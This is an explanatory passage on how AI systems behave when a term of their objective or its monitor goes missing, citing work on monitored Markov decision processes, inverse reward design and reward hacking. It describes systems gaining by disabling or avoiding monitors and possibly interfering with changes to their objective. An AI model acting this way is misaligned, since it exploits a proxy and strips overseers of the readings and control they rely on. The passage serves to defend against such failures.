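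*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with small models and found that the true reward eventually fell as n grew. A softer rule, which sometimes returned a lower-scoring answer, reached the same peak and avoided the decline when the researchers softened it by the right amount. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring answer, but first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. The penalty is another side term that a system could lose.

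Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it limits an agent's planning and execution everywhere, not only where the proxy is wrong. It presents limiting how far ahead a system plans as more promising, because this removes the incentive for schemes whose rewards come many steps later. That might stop a recommender from slowly training its viewers to watch more, but it wouldn't stop it from showing the 12-minute video, because the reward for that is immediate.

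## What should the system do when a term goes missing?

A ceiling on the proxy or a quantiliser limits the damage even if nobody notices that a term is missing. A system that can detect the missing term has more options, but the right one depends on why the term disappeared. If a platform's owners no longer want the survey to count, the recommender should optimise watch time alone. If they still want it to count but the survey data has stopped arriving, the recommender should keep protecting what the survey measured.

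When survey answers stop arriving, the data look the same whether the survey has broken or the term has been retired. Designers can separate the two cases by having the system treat a term as retired only when somebody with the authority to do so changes the objective, and always treat missing answers as a monitoring failure. This rule will sometimes protect a term that nobody wants any more, but the owners can see that mistake in their watch time figures. If the system mistook a broken survey for a retired term, the owners would not have the survey answers they need to notice the mistake.

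### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, built this distinction into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In the monitored version, the monitor that passes on or withholds each reward is a second process with its own states and actions, and using it can carry a reward or a cost. The agent's task is to maximise the total over time of

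environment reward + monitor reward

including every environment reward that it never sees. The monitor affects what the agent observes but not how well it has done, which is why the task stays the same when a human supervisor walks away. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. It receives no negative feedback, but the spill is still bad.

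If the robot can observe each reward at least some of the time, it can learn the best policy and follow it unsupervised. If some rewards are never observable, no amount of experience will reveal the best policy. For that case, Kazemipour and colleagues use a worst-case standard. They assign each of those rewards its lowest possible value and find the best policy under that assumption.

In one illustration, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never observe, which may be another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The worst-case policy takes the gold, even if the treasure chest is there.

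Pure pessimism would stop the agent from finding out which rewards it can observe, so their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, the agent seeks out rewards it has never seen. In the other, it follows the best policy it can find while assuming that every reward it still hasn't seen is the worst possible. They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to the best worst-case policy in all but a limited number of steps. That limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward, so learning can take about twenty times as long if the monitor works a twentieth as often.

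The algorithm beat an earlier one on 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it on the other five. A harder test used a grid with cells whose rewards the agent could never observe. The agent learned to avoid these cells even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time, while an agent using the earlier algorithm kept visiting them. When the researchers supplied a description of the monitor in advance, learning took 30% fewer steps on average.

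That test favours caution because the hidden cells carried a penalty of 10. If they had held a reward, the same policy would have missed it. The method also counts visits to every state, which is impossible in a system as large as a language model.

When a term is lost partway through a run, the algorithm's most useful feature is that it keeps its average of the rewards already observed. If the supervisor leaves late, the agent still has an estimate for every action the supervisor rated, and only the unrated actions get the worst value. This works as long as the supervisor's standards don't change afterwards.

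### What to put in place of a missing reading

In the example with P = x and S = −x²/2, the full objective is highest at x = 1, with a score of 0.5. Suppose x can't exceed 4, so S can't fall below −8. The table compares five responses to losing every reading of S, with a stopped system scored as zero.

| Response | Score at x = 1 | Where x goes | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it as zero | 1 | 4 | 4 |
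| Repeat the last reading, −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Use an accurate model of S | 0.5 | Stays at 1 | 0.5 |
| Assume the worst, −8 | −7 | 4 | −4 |
| Stop the system | 0 | Stays at 1 | 0 |

Replacing the missing term with zero, its last reading or its worst reading lets x rise to 4, where the true value is −4. Each replacement is a constant, so only the proxy affects the choice, as with the recommender's missing survey answers.

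Assuming the worst does help when some options are still observed. If the monitor works up to x = 1.5 and fails beyond it, every setting above 1.5 carries a penalty of 8, so the optimiser stays at 1. If missing readings were counted as zero instead, a system that can jump would go straight to 4. Kazemipour and colleagues' rule has the same limit. If the agent can never observe any environment reward, the rule gives every action the same value, and the choice depends on the monitor's own reward.

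A learned model of the missing term keeps applying the penalty, but it can become outdated. If viewers become twice as sensitive to long videos, the true penalty becomes x² and the best setting for x is 0.5. The old model still keeps x at 1, where the true value is now zero.

A model can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) simulated a robot that waters plants in a room but receives feedback only in the left half. The robot trained a model on that feedback, used its predictions everywhere, and watered plants about equally well in both halves. When the researchers added cacti to the right half, with a penalty for watering them that the robot couldn't observe, it watered them about as often as the plants.

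The optimiser in the x example could have the same problem. Suppose the system has only tried settings between 0.8 and 1.2, and the model fits a straight line through the readings at 0.8 and 1.2. The line's slope is −1, which cancels the proxy's slope of 1, so every setting gets the same score. If noise makes the line slightly shallower, the optimiser raises x to 4.

One remedy is to train several models and use the lowest prediction. Suppose three models all match the last reading at x = 1 but have slopes of −0.8, −1 and −1.2. Scoring each setting by its lowest prediction gives 0.3 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.3 at x = 2, so the optimiser stays at 1. The models' predictions spread further apart as x moves away from the data, so the assumed penalty grows with distance, which is why this works where a single worst value failed.

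Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a version of this with 500 models. This time the robot could see the results of watering both plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. With a single model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the left half, although the figure varied widely between runs. The three-number code for that type was the opposite of the code for a cactus, which probably made it look unusually rewarding. Policies trained to do well under the most pessimistic models watered it about a fifth as often, without neglecting the ordinary plants, but they reduced watering of another unfamiliar type only by about half.

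A system that stops doesn't need to guess, but stopping is suitable only where halting is safe. An agent that halts while moving files between servers, for example, may leave both copies incomplete. Instead of shutting down, a recommender can stop learning and keep ranking videos with its last good settings. Those settings will go stale as videos and viewers change, but this should happen more slowly than an optimiser would exploit a missing penalty.

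### The incentive to disable a monitor

When a missing reading counts as no penalty, the score in the x example rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as the monitor fails, before x has moved. A system that can affect its monitor can therefore easily raise its score by making the monitor fail. This can happen without any planning. If a recommender counts an unanswered survey as no complaint, videos that lead people to close the app before the survey appears will score well, and the system will show more of them.

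Parisi and colleagues tested how agents handle missing rewards in a grid of nine cells. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 10 for stepping on certain cells and lost 0.2 for each step on which it chose to monitor its rewards. An agent that treated missing rewards as zero learned to cross the penalty cells without monitoring and to monitor only when it could collect the positive reward. An agent that learned a model of the rewards avoided the penalty cells and reached the goal without monitoring.

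Under the same rule, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot did the opposite and asked for monitoring all the time, probably because most of its potential gain came from positive rewards for watering, which it received only while monitored. Treating a missing value as zero therefore encourages a system to avoid monitoring that reports penalties and to seek monitoring that reports rewards. Protective terms are often penalties, so zero is usually the wrong default for them.

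The table's last column shows how much the system could gain under the other rules, compared with 0.5 while the monitor works. Repeating the last reading gives no immediate gain, but the system can then raise x to 4 and score 3.5. It can score higher by disabling the monitor at x = 0, when the reading is zero, and then raising x.

An accurate model removes the gain from losing the monitor, because the score is the same with or without it. Some of that gain returns if the model is more lenient than the monitor.

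Assuming the worst also removes it, but only if the proxy x has an upper limit. Without one, the score x − 8 is greater than 0.5 whenever x is greater than 8.5.

Stopping the system removes what it gains by disabling its monitor only if it scores higher running than stopped. If the objective contains only penalties, every score while running is negative, so a system that disables its monitor and gets shut down raises its score to zero.

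Designers can also reward the system for keeping the monitor on. If missing readings count as zero, that reward would have to exceed 3.5 points in the x example to outweigh the gain from switching the monitor off. In several of Kazemipour and colleagues' tests, keeping the monitor on instead reduced the reward by 0.2 per step, so the best policy included switching it off. That is sensible if the rewards never change, but in a live product it would deprive people of readings that could show something had changed.

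A system can also lack a reason to turn a failed monitor back on. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms assume that untested actions are excellent and correct the estimate after trying them. Here the agent takes the nearby coin without seeing its value, so the estimate never falls and the agent never presses the button. The paper's solution is to make the agent sometimes try whatever it has tried least, even if it looks unpromising.

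### Treating the written objective as evidence

A system could also question whether its formula is complete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer intended. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. If w is the written reward and w* the intended one, the probability of writing w is proportional to

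e^(β × true value of the behaviour that w produces in training)

where β measures how skilled the designer is. The system uses this to work backwards from w to a range of possible intentions.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Training had no lava, so a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour, and you can't tell from the written reward whether the designer would object to crossing it. Suppose the robot gives equal odds to a penalty of 10 and to no penalty, and crossing the lava saves 2 points. Crossing then has an average value of −3, so the robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner that is more cautious than this averaging and avoids places where the possible rewards differ widely. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*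 (2023) lists other ways to be cautious, such as maximising the worst possible reward.

The same reasoning can help when two sensors stop agreeing. In another example, one sensor reads some cells as grass and another reads them as the target. A robot that literally follows the written reward goes to those cells because the reward relies on only one sensor. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors detect.

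This method suits terms that designers never thought of, and it could also help with a broken monitor, since the formula still contains the term. It works poorly when someone deletes a term by mistake. Suppose that before training the designer could write either P or P + S, and the system treats each as equally likely to be the intended objective. With β = 1 and x limited to 4, a designer who wanted P + S would write P only about 1% of the time, because the result would be so bad, while a designer who wanted only P would write it about 95% of the time. On seeing P alone, the system would therefore conclude with about 99% probability that the designer didn't want S. To avoid this error, it would need to account for accidental edits or require confirmation before accepting a deletion.

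### Calling in a person

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to include a person who checks the world at regular intervals and can replace the objective or switch the system off. Proposition 3 covers the worst case, in which the system might raise a measured attribute by a tiny amount while lowering an omitted one enormously. Running the system for any length of time could then do serious harm, so switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

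"Consequences of Misaligned AI" also covers an "efficient" system, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for measured ones, since few systems would destroy something for almost no gain. Theorem 3 shows that such a system can be useful with an incomplete objective if the person includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most true value per unit of resources. Near the starting state, each trade then moves resources to attributes where they add more true value, so raising the proxy also raises true value.

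In the recommender with four attributes and a cap on the sum of their squares, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. If revenue is 1, engagement quality 7, and diversity and wellbeing 5 each, revenue has by far the highest sensitivity, so an efficient system that optimises revenue alone would improve things for a while.

This doesn't work for a system that has already settled at its balance. All four attributes are then at 5 and equally sensitive, so none is clearly safe to optimise alone, and the system should hold its position. If diversity and wellbeing have dropped out and fallen to 3, while the other two have risen to 6.4, the missing attributes are the most sensitive. The new objective should therefore contain only the two terms the old one lost, and someone has to find another way to measure them, such as phoning a sample of users.

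Proposition 4 shows how often the person has to intervene. Improvement is guaranteed if the system's speed multiplied by the time between checks is small enough to keep it within the region where Theorem 3 holds. The x example shows why speed matters. If the term disappears at x = 1, the loss of true value by the next check is

(speed × time between checks)² / 2

If the system learns at a speed of 1, checking every 0.2 units of time limits the loss to 0.02. At ten times that speed, the loss reaches 2 by the first check. A team that can't check more often can get the same protection by slowing the system's learning.

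Proposition 5 combines human checks with a ban on changing anything outside the current objective. At each check, the person asks the system to trade off the most and least sensitive attributes while holding the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. But all these results assume that the person can see the whole state of the world and knows what it is worth, and that the system doesn't interfere with attempts to change its objective. A system that gains from a missing term may have a reason to interfere.

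### Weakening the incentive that remains

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on employees with several tasks suggests another response. When an employer can't measure one task, it may be best to pay less for the other. Suppose a unit of the measured task is worth v₁ to the employer, a unit of the unmeasured task is worth v₂, and each extra unit of the first displaces k units of the second. A bonus of b per unit leads the worker to do more of the measured task until another unit costs the worker b in effort. That unit is worth v₁ − kv₂ to the employer, so, ignoring risk, the best bonus is

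b = v₁ − kv₂

If both tasks are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the employer should pay a bonus of half what the measured task is worth. If k is 1, the best bonus is zero, so the employer should pay a fixed salary.

This relies on the worker having some other reason to do the unmeasured task. An optimiser with only P left has no other reason, and halving P doesn't change which option scores highest. Lowering P's weight helps only if another term remains to balance it. For example, if S is made up of two halves, each equal to −x²/4, and one fails, x rises to 2. Halving P's weight brings x back to 1. If both halves fail, P's weight should go to zero, which amounts to stopping the optimiser.

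A team could automate this by tying the proxy's weight to the side terms that are still returning values. This link would also remove much of the system's incentive to disable a monitor, because losing a penalty would shrink the reward from the proxy.

### Alarms for each term

An alarm on the total score is a poor way to detect a lost term. When a missing penalty counts as zero, the total rises, so an alarm triggered only by a drop would not go off. A sudden unexplained improvement should also trigger a check.

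A separate alarm can check that each term's readings are arriving. It can react faster when readings normally arrive more often. If a platform usually gets one survey answer per 10,000 views, then 10,000 views will pass without an answer about 37% of the time by chance. For 50,000 views, that chance is about 0.7%, so the alarm could reasonably go off after that many views without an answer.

Counting readings doesn't catch a sensor that keeps repeating the same value or a program that fills gaps with the old average. The alarm should also check that readings vary between options and exclude values the software has filled in.

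Gradient share is a more direct measure of whether a term still influences learning. With one proxy and one side term, it is

size of λ∇S / (size of λ∇S + size of ∇P)

When the two terms balance, their gradients are equal in size, so the protective term's share of the gradient is 50%. The share falls to zero if someone deletes the term or its readings become constant. In a neural network, engineers can compute each term's gradient separately on a sample of the training data every few hundred steps. They should measure the gradients after the training method has applied any rescaling, since GRPO can cancel the weights developers choose.

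Gradient share can fail to show that one term has outweighed another. If the weight on P doubles in the x example, the share of S drops from 50% to 33%, then returns to 50% as the system settles at its new balance, x = 2. An alarm that checks only occasionally might miss the dip. The value of S, however, falls from −0.5 to −2 and stays there, so a team should track that value as well.

Agents that follow written instructions have no gradient to measure, but the software can check after each compaction that every standing rule is still in the model's context. Pinning the rules makes this check easy.

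Teams can test these alarms by disconnecting each side term in a copy of the system, away from real users. The test shows whether the alarm goes off and how much the system's behavior changes before it does. It can also reveal that two terms depend on the same data feed.

### Putting the term back

Restoring a term to the objective doesn't immediately restore the system's earlier behaviour. Suppose the x system loses S at x = 1, drifts to x = 4 over three units of time and then gets S back. It returns towards 1, but takes about 3.4 units of time to reach 1.1. The cumulative loss of true value is 4.5 points during the drift and 2.25 during the return, so a third of the total loss occurs after S is restored.

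The team can undo the training that happened without the term by loading a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system) from before the failure. To choose the right one, they have to know when the term stopped working, which may be well before anyone noticed. Saving each term's readings and gradient share with every checkpoint helps them work this out. It also helps to keep old checkpoints for longer than a failure is likely to go undetected.

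Some systems may never recover unless they are rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. GRPO learns only from answers the model produces, so if good answers have become very rare, a restored reward has almost nothing to reinforce.

Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo what happened outside the system. Deleted emails stay deleted unless there is a backup, and video makers who changed their style to suit the damaged ranking may not change back. In the first year after English practices regained their payment for BMI checks, the share of patients checked recovered only about half of its earlier fall.

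Data collected while the term was missing can also affect later versions of the system. If a recommender showed mostly videos that held attention without satisfying people, its logs will contain few examples of other kinds of videos. A team that trains the next version on those logs may reproduce some of the same behaviour, even if the survey is working again. Marking the affected period lets engineers leave that data out or give it less weight.
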